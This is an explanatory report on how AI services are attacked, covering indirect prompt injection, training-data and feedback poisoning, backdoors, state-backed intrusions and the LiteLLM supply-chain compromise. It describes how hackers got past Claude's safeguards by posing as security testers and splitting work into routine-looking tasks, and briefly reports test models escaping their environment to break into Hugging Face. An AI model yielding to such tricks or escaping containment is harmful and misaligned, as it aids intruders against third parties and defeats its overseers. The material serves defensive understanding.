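# State-backed attacks on AI services: how attackers get in, how the services fail from within, and what stops them

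## What is an AI service made of, and where can an outsider reach it?

An AI service consists of a model and the software, data and connections through which people use it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. A developer sets them through training. The model takes in text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and produces more tokens one at a time. It needs the surrounding software to look things up, recall earlier conversations or send messages.

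Attacks on AI services aim to make them leak, misbehave, stall or break down. The attackers include curious users, criminals and state-backed groups, meaning hackers whom a government or security firm attributes to a state. They all face the same systems, but a state-backed group can usually reach further into them because it has the resources to spend months attacking a supplier, while a hobbyist tries the chat window.

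A hypothetical ministry that pays housing grants has a help-desk assistant on its website, where members of the public type questions. The assistant looks up information in the ministry's documents, which include public guidance, internal procedure notes and letters from applicants. It can also send email from the ministry's address. The ministry rents the assistant's model from a developer. Twice a year, a contractor fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. These examples are past conversations that users rated as helpful.

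This ministry is invented, but governments already run similar services. Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers questions from official guidance and takes no actions for its users. Ukraine's Diia.AI can act on a request. When a user asks for an income certificate, the assistant fills in the data and the user receives the certificate by email, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Digital Transformation's *A year of AI-driven transformation*. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reported that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and it had delivered over 6,000 certificates.

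### One request, from the screen and back

Suppose an applicant asks the help desk why her grant is late. Published documents about GOV.UK Chat show how such a service handles her question. The user's app sends it through a proxy to an HTTP interface, an address that programs call, as Government Digital Service's *Support GOV.UK Chat* explains. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gives a fuller account in *GOV.UK Chat*, a record published in October 2025, when the service was still in a pilot. Software first compares the question with fixed patterns for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects it if one matches. Otherwise, the question goes into an encrypted database, where the next step retrieves it.

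Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the next step, in which a model sorts the question by intent (a greeting, a request for advice, a real query about guidance) and selects a response strategy from a predefined set. For a real query, the service retrieves documents and adds them to the context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next token. To find these documents, a second, smaller model converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The search index holds a similar list for every passage of guidance and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In the pilot, the index covered about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. The publishing system sends the index a new copy of a page each time an editor publishes or updates it, so anyone who can publish eligible guidance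 on GOV.UK can, in effect, get text into the model's context.

The service now assembles the context from its operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved passages, earlier exchanges and the question. In many services, the context then goes through a gateway, which is software that passes requests to one or more models and holds the keys to them. The context then reaches an inference server, the program that loads the weights and runs the model. GOV.UK Chat rents this layer through Amazon's Bedrock platform, while other organisations run their own. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, observes that individuals and small teams with little security expertise often run inference servers that are open to untrusted networks.

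GOV.UK Chat passes the model's draft answer through another model, which checks the tone, the quality and whether the answer strays into advice. The user sees the answer only after this check, with links to the source pages. The service keeps questions and answers for 12 months.

The ministry's help desk has one more step because its model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools. To send an email, the model produces a text request containing an address and a message, and ordinary software carries it out. The result goes back into the context, and the cycle repeats until the task is done, the budget runs out or the model refuses. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on such agents, recommends treating the model at this step as an "untrusted code generator" whose output other software must check before anything runs. Each tool also comes with a plain-language description.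 Yang and colleagues point out that the model takes in this description as trusted context, so whoever writes it can reach the model through it.

Some outsiders try to attack AI services through the chat interface that the public uses. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 attempts during two public pilots to "jailbreak" the assistant, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response. According to DSIT, specialists who also tested the defences found them resilient overall but could not guarantee that every attempt would fail.

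Some attackers reach the model without using the chat window. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes "query access", the ability to send the model questions, from "resource control", the ability to change documents that the model takes in while running. An applicant who posts a letter to the ministry has a little resource control, because the ministry files the letter and the retrieval system may later pass it to the model. If text in the letter makes the model follow the applicant's instructions, the attack is an indirect prompt injection.

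Operators can also expose the systems behind a chat service to the internet by mistake. Yang and colleagues write that an inference server with no login lets a stranger use expensive processors, copy the models or tamper with them. A configuration file that a web server makes public by accident can reveal the keys to an organisation's model accounts.

### The slower path, from web page to weights

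A request takes seconds, but outside text shapes the model's weights over months of training that begin long before the ministry signs a contract. NIST describes the usual stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a huge quantity of raw internet text. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model in the same way on a much smaller set of example answers. People then compare pairs of outputs, and their choices train a separate model to score answers. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to favour outputs that score well.

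Much of the exposure comes from the amount of text needed in the first stage. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (individual weights) may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. A person reading 250 tokens a minute without stopping would need about 84,000 years to read it all, so developers gather and check the text by machine.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the sources of its training text in its *Model training notice*. Its crawler collects public web pages, skipping password-protected ones and obeying requests not to crawl. The company also buys datasets, takes open ones, obtains others by agreement, and uses some of its users' conversations. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and datasets from the code-sharing site GitHub and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.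 But in other disclosures that PYMNTS, a business news outlet, compared, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified any datasets. A list of sources could also help an attacker find where planted text might be picked up, though Common Crawl is already well known.

Developers filter data between collecting it and training on it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card mentions deduplication, which removes repeated text, and classification, which sorts text by kind. Such methods work best on material that a developer can describe beforehand, so a page that an attacker has written to pass for ordinary prose is harder to filter out.

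User feedback gives an attacker a more direct way in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that since 25 September 2025 Claude.ai has been able to train on conversations unless the user opts out, whereas previously users had to opt in. Conversations that users submit as feedback, or that the company flags for safety review, may be used even after an opt-out. An operator can close this route for its own service. The British government, for example, says it does not use GOV.UK Chat conversations to train the underlying models, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*. The invented ministry has left the route open, so anyone who holds a few hundred conversations with the help desk and rates them all as helpful can contribute to the contractor's next round of fine-tuning. Planting data so that a model trained on it behaves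 as the attacker wants is called poisoning. The term also covers planting documents in a store that a service searches.

### Who can write to what

Attackers differ in motive, but what they can do depends mostly on which part of the service they can change. The table lists the attack surfaces that Dehghantanha, NIST, and Yang and colleagues catalogue, as they apply to the help desk.

| Layer | Who can write to it | What an attacker gains there | What failure looks like |
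|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page and its interface | Anyone | Text in front of the model; a way to pile on load | Answers that break the ministry's rules; long waits |
| Gateway | The ministry's engineers; the maintainers of the gateway software | Keys to every model and a view of every question | Bills nobody can explain; private questions in strangers' hands |
| Inference server | Its operator; anyone on the network if it asks for no login | Free computing; a chance to copy or swap the model | Slow answers; a model other than the one the ministry tested |
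| Model weights | The developer; the contractor | A lasting change in behaviour, or a copy to keep | Normal answers in tests, wrong ones on inputs the attacker chooses |
| Training data | Website owners; data sellers; users who rate answers | A slow, indirect influence on the weights | A false claim or hidden habit that survives every restart |
| Retrieval store | Staff who publish documents; applicants whose letters the ministry files | Influence over answers on a whole subject | Confident wrong answers with a source attached |
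| Email tool and its description | The tool's makers; administrators | The ministry's own authority | Emails from the ministry that no official wanted |
| Memory and logs | Every user, by asking; staff | Personal details; influence over later conversations | Leaked questions; planted instructions that resurface weeks later |
| Outside software beneath all of these | Programmers the ministry has never met | Code running inside the ministry's systems | Almost anything, often after a routine update |

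The last row covers supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker compromises a component that the victim installs or relies on. The retrieval store also matters, because the help desk lets the public add letters to it. Dehghantanha lists the indexing of an organisation's private documents among the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system, along with the weights, the system prompt, the stored passwords and the software that runs the tools.

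How long an attacker's influence lasts also varies by layer. In Dehghantanha's classification, a malicious prompt normally lasts for one session, a planted document lasts as long as it stays in the index, and a compromised component can return with each update.

### Three properties, and failing from within

Security engineers sort damage by which of three properties it affects. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. The help desk loses confidentiality when one applicant sees another's letter. Integrity means that the service does what its operator intends and that its data stay as their rightful authors left them. The help desk loses integrity when it gives an applicant a false eligibility rule. Availability means that users get timely and consistent access. NIST uses the same division but calls the first property "privacy". It also adds a fourth aim for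 attackers, misuse, which means getting around a model's restrictions to harm third parties with it.

One attack can damage several properties at once. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), sorts eleven kinds of impact under the three headings and identifies system takeover as the one that can lead to all the others. It lists only wasted computation under availability. This is little evidence of how often services stall, because the guide assumes ordinary network security is in place and leaves out conventional attacks.

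Many of the failures in the table share a feature that the three properties do not capture. A service fails from within when each component works as built, but the service fails because it accepts an attacker's text, data, code or load as legitimate. The help desk can fail this way through any of the four:

- The search index returns the most relevant letter, the model follows an instruction in it, and the email tool sends the message that the model requested.
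- The contractor's training run learns faithfully from conversations that an attacker staged.
- The gateway installs a correctly signed update that an intruder slipped into the maintainer's release.
- The inference server works through thousands of very long questions, all of them valid, while applicants wait.

No component has crashed, and most logs would show normal operation. A programming error in the email tool that let a stranger run commands would be a different kind of failure, because the tool would be doing something its makers never built it to do. A patch would fix it. Real intrusions often combine both kinds of failure.

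Security engineers have long known part of this as the "confused deputy" problem, in which a component is tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable".

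### Why a model differs from ordinary software

His reason is how text reaches the model. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases, and for years attackers broke into websites by typing SQL commands into fields meant for names or addresses. The solution was the parameterised query, in which the programmer sets the command first and passes the user's text separately. The database engine then cannot interpret that text as a command, whatever it contains.

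A language model has no separate inputs for instructions and data. The system prompt, the retrieved letter and the applicant's question all arrive as one stream of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Developers can mark some of the stream as data, or train the model to give the operator's instructions priority. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish data from instructions. NIST calls the flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. Both agree that the cause is data and instructions sharing one channel, but they disagree about what the comparison suggests to engineers. David C has the better case here, because engineers who hear "SQL injection" will expect a complete fix, and he thinks there may never be one.

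The other difference is that nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code. In the email tool's code, a programmer can find the line that chooses the recipient and work out what it will do with any address. A model's weights can contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. NIST reports that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that the model learned naturally from its data. Methods for detecting backdoors exist, but researchers designed most of them for image classifiers with fixed visual triggers, and one approach requires training thousands of additional models. NIST also considers using the kind of mathematical proofs that engineers use to verify cryptographic protocols, but notes that the randomness in machine learning makes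 this harder.

That leaves testing, which for a model is statistical. Yang and colleagues point out that a scanner can establish that a server runs a version with a known flaw, whereas someone testing a model has to estimate how often, and under which rewordings, it can be made to misbehave. Suppose the help desk gives a harmful answer to one question in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 random questions has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. GOV.UK Chat handled more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after its quiet release in March 2026 (Hargrove, 2026, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*), so a fault that rare would probably have reached a member of the public by then. These odds assume that questions arrive at random, but an attacker keeps rewording until something works, and one who has planted a backdoor already knows the input that triggers it, which the tester is almost certain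 never to try.

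## Which states have attacked AI companies, and what were they after?

Security firms, AI developers and governments have blamed groups linked to China, North Korea and Russia for breaking into, or trying to break into, organisations that develop AI or build products with it. Few such cases are public. The best-documented attempt by a suspected state-backed group on the staff of a leading AI developer failed, and the North Korean groups that got further seem mostly to have wanted money.

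Nearly every case depends on attribution, which means deciding who was behind an intrusion. Investigators group incidents that share servers, malware or working habits into a cluster and give the cluster a name. They then argue that the people behind it work for a particular government, often based on their victims and the information they looked for. An investigator can therefore be sure that the same people broke into two universities but much less sure who they work for.

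### Theft of AI research

In May 2024, someone who claimed to be having trouble with an AI tool emailed fewer than ten people. Proofpoint's *Security Brief* (2024) reported that all of them seemed to have a direct connection to one leading US AI organisation, which it did not name. The details of the problem were supposedly in an attached zip file. Anyone who opened the file inside would have seen a harmless document while SugarGh0st, a program that lets a remote operator control the machine, was installed in the background. Such narrow phishing campaigns are rare, according to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*.

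OpenAI was almost certainly the unnamed organisation, because its case study *SweetSpecter* (October 2024) describes emails sent in the same month as that attack, with an attachment of the same name. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed support and wrote to employees' work and personal accounts. OpenAI learned of the campaign from an outside security team, then contacted the employees and found that its filters had kept the emails out of their work inboxes. When it examined the servers behind the campaign, it also found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using them, whose holders had asked about software vulnerabilities and about which themes would interest government employees.

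The evidence linking the campaign to China is weak. Traces in the malware suggested that its operators worked in Chinese, but Proofpoint had no other evidence for the attribution and filed the group under a provisional label it uses for clusters it has not observed enough. OpenAI wrote of a "suspected China-based adversary" and relied on an unnamed "credible source". If that source was Proofpoint, which supplied OpenAI's picture of the email, the two accounts are not independent. The use of SugarGh0st is also weak evidence of who was responsible. Cisco Talos, the research team that first described the malware, took the campaign as a sign that more people were using it, which would make it less useful for identifying any one group.

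Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI, because they targeted so few people, all AI experts, and sought an introduction to "technical personnel". It also pointed to a Reuters report of 8 May that the US government was moving to limit Chinese access to generative AI. The timing is weak evidence of motive, because Proofpoint first saw the malicious files that same day and the hackers had probably prepared them before the article appeared. BNN Bloomberg (2024), reporting OpenAI's disclosure, noted that China's government has repeatedly denied US hacking allegations in general and complained of smear campaigns.

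Two years later, the US security company CrowdStrike (2026) accused China in a headline of stealing AI capabilities it could not build. It reported that China-linked groups had made more than 58% of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" against technology companies. It also reported that one North Korean group, which it calls Famous Chollima, had made 47% of state-sponsored "interactive intrusions" against the same sector. These shares add up to more than 105%, so they must be of different totals.

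In an interactive intrusion, which CrowdStrike also calls a hands-on-keyboard operation, a person works inside the victim's systems instead of leaving malware to run by itself. CrowdStrike's public summary does not define "targeted" and gives no totals for targeted or interactive intrusions. If Famous Chollima carried out 47% of the state-sponsored interactive intrusions, China-linked groups carried out at most 53%, and less if other states' hackers were also active. Criminals carried out 65% of all interactive operations against the sector, which leaves at most 35% for states. Famous Chollima therefore accounted for at most about 16% of all interactive operations (0.47 × 0.35), and all other state-backed groups together for at most about 19%.

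Both of CrowdStrike's headline figures cover the whole technology sector from April 2025 to March 2026. AI developers are some part of that sector, and CrowdStrike does not say how large a part. Its summary is also more careful than its headline. There, CrowdStrike writes only that AI capabilities are "likely" a high-value target, which it infers from China's policy of technological self-sufficiency. It gives three examples of Chinese activity:

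- One group went after technology firms in East and Southeast Asia, especially mail systems that might carry government communications.
- Another tried passwords against more than 340 mostly American organisations in many sectors.
- A third repeatedly exploited vulnerabilities at North American technology firms and kept its access.

None of the examples names an AI developer or mentions a stolen model. The figures are reasonable evidence that China-linked groups often break into technology firms, but poor evidence of what they took. CrowdStrike also sells protection to such firms, so it may benefit from an alarming headline.

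Chips are another possible target for a state that wants to catch up in AI. In an October case study, OpenAI (2025) reported banning ChatGPT accounts whose users were preparing phishing messages and scripts. It judged that the activity showed signs of work for Chinese intelligence, including the use of Chinese and an interest in Taiwan's semiconductor sector. That interest may not have been about AI, since chips have many other uses.

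So far there is better evidence of criminals stealing from AI developers than of states doing so. In May 2026 a gang known as TeamPCP offered to sell nearly 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral for $25,000, according to the Russian news report *Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ* (CNews, 2026). Mistral confirmed the break-in but said that the code did not come from its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were untouched. The low price is consistent with Mistral's account. In the same campaign, the intruders reached two OpenAI employees' devices and obtained credentials for some of the company's internal code.

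### Spying on many subjects, with AI among them

The most detailed public account of Chinese-linked spying related to AI concerns hospitals and universities. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026), in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, report that a group Google calls UNC6508 got into a server at a North American medical research institution in September 2023. The server ran REDCap, a program for research surveys and databases. Google could not confirm how the hackers got in.

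Three months later they installed malware that recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in and copied itself into each new version of REDCap. After more than a year, they used stolen credentials to get into an administrator's account on the institution's email system. There they set up an ordinary mail rule that sent copies of emails containing certain words to a Gmail account. The activity continued until November 2025. Google also found the malware at several other organisations in the United States and Canada.

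The rule's word list is unusually good evidence of what the hackers wanted. It covered military strategy, American operations in the Indo-Pacific, drones, offensive hacking programmes, AI and medical research. One entry was chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that had caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province in July 2025. The list strongly suggests that the hackers were spying, and AI was one of many subjects on it.

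The case against the Chinese state is weaker than it first looks. Whitsell and colleagues have "high confidence" that UNC6508 was responsible, because the intrusions shared infrastructure, malware and types of target. They link UNC6508 to Beijing because its priorities match those of earlier Chinese state espionage. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026), a September 2026 Google report went further and presented proprietary AI research as the group's specific target. The June word list doesn't support the claim that AI research was the specific target, though Google may have seen more evidence since then.

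A Russian operation came closer to taking AI technology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied its parts. It seemed particularly interested in firmware for AI vision. Its main targets were Ukrainian officials and soldiers, so it was probably after military intelligence rather than a shortcut to better AI.

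Anthropic could follow this operation closely because the hackers ran much of it with Claude. It bases its attribution on a Russian-speaking operator, methods and targets typical of Russian state espionage, and agreement with public reports that tie the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group. Anthropic does not report a reply from the Russian government.

### Money, customers and disruption

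North Korea's best-known method is to have operatives apply for remote IT jobs under false identities. CrowdStrike found that one group, Famous Chollima, used AI to improve the invented personas and set up American front companies. An employer that hires one of these operatives gives them a laptop and a login. CrowdStrike considers the salaries the main purpose, since the revenue goes to the regime.

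Sometimes the worker takes data as well. According to the US Justice Department, between 19 January and 2 April 2024 an overseas member of one such scheme got into the laptop and files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen material included technical data under US arms-export controls. Six American helpers, whose services included setting up accounts to receive the workers' pay, earned nearly $700,000. This is the best-established case in the record, because it went to court and a judge has sentenced two of the Americans. It does not establish that the North Koreans chose the company for its AI, since they may have taken whatever job they could get and looked through its files afterwards.

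The attack on Mastra in June 2026 also combined AI victims with a financial motive. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack* describes Mastra as a free framework for building AI agents. Hackers took over a maintainer's account and published new versions of more than 140 packages, all of which pulled in a malicious component. Microsoft (2026) found that the malware checked browsers for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On some machines, the hackers then installed a second program that gave them lasting control.

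Two days after the attack, Microsoft attributed it with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean group that mainly steals cryptocurrency. Microsoft recognised the second program and some of the servers from the group's earlier campaigns, which is stronger evidence than similar targets. It also blames Sapphire Sleet for compromising Axios, a popular JavaScript package. CrowdStrike blames Stardust Chollima for that attack, but Microsoft lists the two names as overlapping, so the two firms, each with its own data, largely agree on who compromised Axios. Neither firm reports a response from North Korea.

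Mastra also shows why an attacker might target a supplier to reach its customers. One maintainer's account gave access to every developer or automated build system that installed the new versions. CrowdStrike writes that China-linked groups, too, try to get into customers' systems through technology firms, and its example of the Asian mail systems fits. There is good evidence of this aim in attacks on ordinary software suppliers, but none of these accounts describes a state-backed group going through an AI developer to reach the people who use its models.

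There is hardly any evidence of disruption. None of the intrusions above seems to have aimed at stopping an AI service or corrupting its answers. In February, Google (2026) wrote that it had observed no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups, the industry's term for patient, well-resourced hackers who usually work for a state. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) added in May that attackers were concentrating on the software around models. Its main example was the compromise of the widely used gateway LiteLLM, for which TeamPCP claimed responsibility. Google sees its own products and its clients' incidents, so it could miss a quiet intrusion at a rival. A state might also keep an ability to sabotage in reserve for a crisis.

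### Attacks that use AI against other victims

Some incidents cited as attacks on AI were attacks on banks, ministries and manufacturers by hackers who used AI as a tool. The distinction matters to defenders because the ministry from the previous section could protect its help desk perfectly and still lose its payroll records to hackers with a good coding agent.

The best-known example began in mid-September 2025, when hackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use Anthropic's AI to Launch Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that a human chose the target. A framework built around Claude then split the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of the model, which mapped the target's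 systems and looked for flaws. Once a human had approved the next stage, Claude exploited the flaws, collected passwords and sorted through data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. At one unnamed technology company, Claude searched databases for proprietary information and grouped the results by their value to an intelligence service.

The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for legitimate security-testing firms and giving it small tasks that each looked routine by itself. Tricking Claude into helping them was an attack on an AI service, of the kind NIST calls misuse, but the data they stole belonged to other organisations.

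As many as four of the intrusions succeeded, none of them at a US government body, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the campaign, based on the servers the hackers used and other clues. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025) noted that no independent agency had yet confirmed this. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the claim "unfounded speculation".

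On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several government agencies, including networks used by the CIA and FBI. The intruders used Artex, an AI hacking tool that floods a target with attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* reports that a Chinese engineer released the tool in the summer of 2026 to help organisations defend themselves, and that attackers then adopted it. That week the US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned that it was seeing such tools increasingly often.

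It is unclear how far the hackers got. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* says that CISA and the FBI declined to comment, and that the Chinese embassy replied that China opposes hacking and that others were using the subject to smear it. President Trump did not dispute the story, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us." The attribution may well be right, but the only public evidence so far is what officials told a newspaper. The reported victims were government networks and included no AI developers.

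Google's September 2026 report describes a case that falls between the two kinds. Suspected members of UNC6508 installed an open-weight model, one that anybody can download and run, in cloud systems they had already broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) gives two advantages for the hackers: the victim supplied the computing power, and no commercial AI company could monitor their prompts. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign because it ran on Anthropic's service, but when a model runs in a victim's cloud, the victim has to detect the misuse.

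The hackers used AI, but they also took a resource that AI services need. SiliconANGLE describes a simpler case from April, in which another attacker found an exposed access token and used it to rent high-performance processors at the victim's expense. Google only suspects that UNC6508 was behind the cloud-hosted models, so this attribution is weaker than the one for the hospital intrusions.

### How far to trust an attribution

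Investigators used to assume that an operation that hit many victims at once with custom tools probably had a government's staff and budget behind it. Anthropic now considers this unreliable. In its September 2026 report, a lone activist with stolen keys to an AI service, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The method of the 2025 Claude campaign had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, partly because free software now reproduces much of it. The use of Artex alone doesn't establish the user's nationality either. An attack on AI infrastructure may even happen without any person intending it. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reported that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke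 into the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

The remaining clues to an attacker's identity are servers, reused malware, language and choice of victims. Reused private malware and servers, as in the Mastra case, are hard for an outsider to imitate, while language is easier to fake. Choice of victims is the weakest clue when the target is an AI company, because so many people want what these companies have. Unpublished AI research would interest a Chinese intelligence officer, but gangs also target AI companies for money. TeamPCP tried to sell Mistral's code, and other gangs have threatened to publish stolen models unless their owners paid.

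Denials reveal little about whether an accusation is true. Beijing responded to the 2025 campaign and the Artex report in almost the same way, and would presumably do so whether or not an accusation was true. Independent evidence is more useful, but outsiders have often lacked it. When Anthropic announced the 2025 campaign, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, praised the company's openness but asked how it had identified the group as Chinese-backed and which companies and agencies had been targeted.

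Anthropic has not named the 30 targets. CrowdStrike does not identify the technology firms behind its percentages, and OpenAI disclosed the phishing of its staff five months after it happened. An AI developer could be among the unnamed victims without the public knowing. The victim might not know either, given that UNC6508 went unnoticed for more than a year.

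## How do attackers get in through the software around a model?

Most of an AI service is ordinary software, and an attacker who can change that software doesn't need to trick the model. The gateway is especially valuable to control because it holds model keys. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*, a thief with such keys can run their own work at the victim's expense, read past conversations on some providers, insert answers into products that customers use, and run up the bill.

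Other parts attract attackers for similar reasons. Inference servers run on expensive processors, and operators sometimes leave them open to the internet. Workflow tools, which let staff connect models to mailboxes and databases with little or no programming, store a login for each system they connect. Package registries are public collections of software components, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Developers' machines automatically fetch components from them, along with any others those components depend on, so anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can get code onto many machines.

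This software is also new. Trend Micro notes that small teams or single developers maintain many AI packages, and that pressure to ship features leads companies to adopt them with little checking. LiteLLM, a free gateway to more than 100 models, had 3.4 million downloads a day by March 2026. The security firm Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it examined. Some organisations may not have known they had it, because several popular frameworks for building agents install it as a component.

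### The LiteLLM compromise

The attack on LiteLLM began at Aqua Security, the security company that makes Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known flaws. Thousands of projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new release. A scanner has to read almost everything in the build system, which often includes passwords and keys.

In late February 2026, an intruder exploited a badly configured step in Trivy's build system and stole the access token of an automated Aqua account. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and started replacing its credentials, but did not replace them all at once. Trend Micro quotes Aqua as saying that the attackers "may have been privy to refreshed tokens".

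On 19 March the criminal gang TeamPCP tampered with the scanner Trivy, using credentials that still worked. Projects often request a component by its tag, a label such as a version number. The component's owner can move a tag from one copy of the code to another. TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, so that they pointed to code that stole passwords. The real scan still ran afterwards and gave normal results.

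LiteLLM's build system then ran a compromised copy of Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain why this was enough to lose control of LiteLLM's releases. The build system fetched Trivy without specifying an exact copy. All the build steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read secrets intended for other steps. Those secrets included long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM, among them the one for PyPI.

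At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the company's release process. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran when the gateway started. Thirteen minutes after the first upload, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.8, whose malicious code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

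The code collected more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud logins and keys to AI models, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. On machines other than build servers, it also installed a program that checked for new instructions every 50 minutes. Trend Micro found code for spreading across a cluster of machines, but no confirmed case of the attackers using it.

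A bug in 1.82.8 exposed the attackers by making their code launch copies of itself until machines ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, ran into the problem while testing a plugin that had installed LiteLLM indirectly, through another component. Trend Micro thinks the theft could have continued for days or weeks without the bug. After a researcher posted a warning on GitHub, 121 hijacked accounts flooded the discussion, mostly with generic praise. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the attackers also used a maintainer's account to close the report as "not planned".

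Sources disagree about how long the altered packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. In Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch discovered the problem at 11:48 and PyPI blocked downloads at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. Trend Micro also gives about three hours. The longer figure is more plausible, because 40 minutes would mean PyPI acted half an hour before the discovery that supposedly prompted it. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 that day to check for signs of the attack.

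### How many organisations were exposed?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the security firm CloudSEK. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that CloudSEK counted more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines, the automated sequences that build and publish software. Its list includes Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Siemens and the London Stock Exchange Group. CloudSEK calls these figures "reconstructed exposure" and warns that they do not prove an attacker got into every organisation on the list or stole every credential.

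Others have repeated the number with less care. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, writes that the attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* gives the same two figures, but it is an AI-generated entry with no independent count. Another security firm, SOCRadar, disputes the cause. It found that most of the 2,500 were affected earlier, probably through Trivy. If so, LiteLLM accounts for far fewer.

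The police estimate is lower, even though it covers the gang's campaign and not just LiteLLM. At a press conference in August, the Australian Federal Police said that the gang's malicious code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations (transcribed in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement*, 2026). Police also alleged that the gang had stolen more than half a million credentials, and they put the victims' clean-up costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. They expected to find more victims in the data they had seized.

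When Trend Micro published its analysis, nobody had publicly confirmed that the attackers had used any of the secrets they took from LiteLLM's users. DCOD's *TeamPCP* (2026), a Swiss summary of an investigation by the magazine WIRED, names GitHub and the European Commission among the wider campaign's other victims.

The LiteLLM attack is also weaker evidence than it seems that attackers seek out AI gateways. CloudSEK and Trend Micro both concluded that TeamPCP did not originally target LiteLLM. The group stole whatever keys Trivy could reach, and one of them happened to let it publish a gateway. The attackers did recognise what that key gave them, since they registered their imitation LiteLLM address shortly before the attack.

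### Criminals and states use the same route

Some early public reports confidently blamed North Korea for the LiteLLM attack. Trend Micro compared several explanations and concluded, with moderate confidence, that TeamPCP was a small criminal team. The code contained jokes from English-language internet culture, and the group attacked whoever was vulnerable, including online shops and payment companies of little interest to a spy. The FBI's July advisory, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), also treats the group as criminal.

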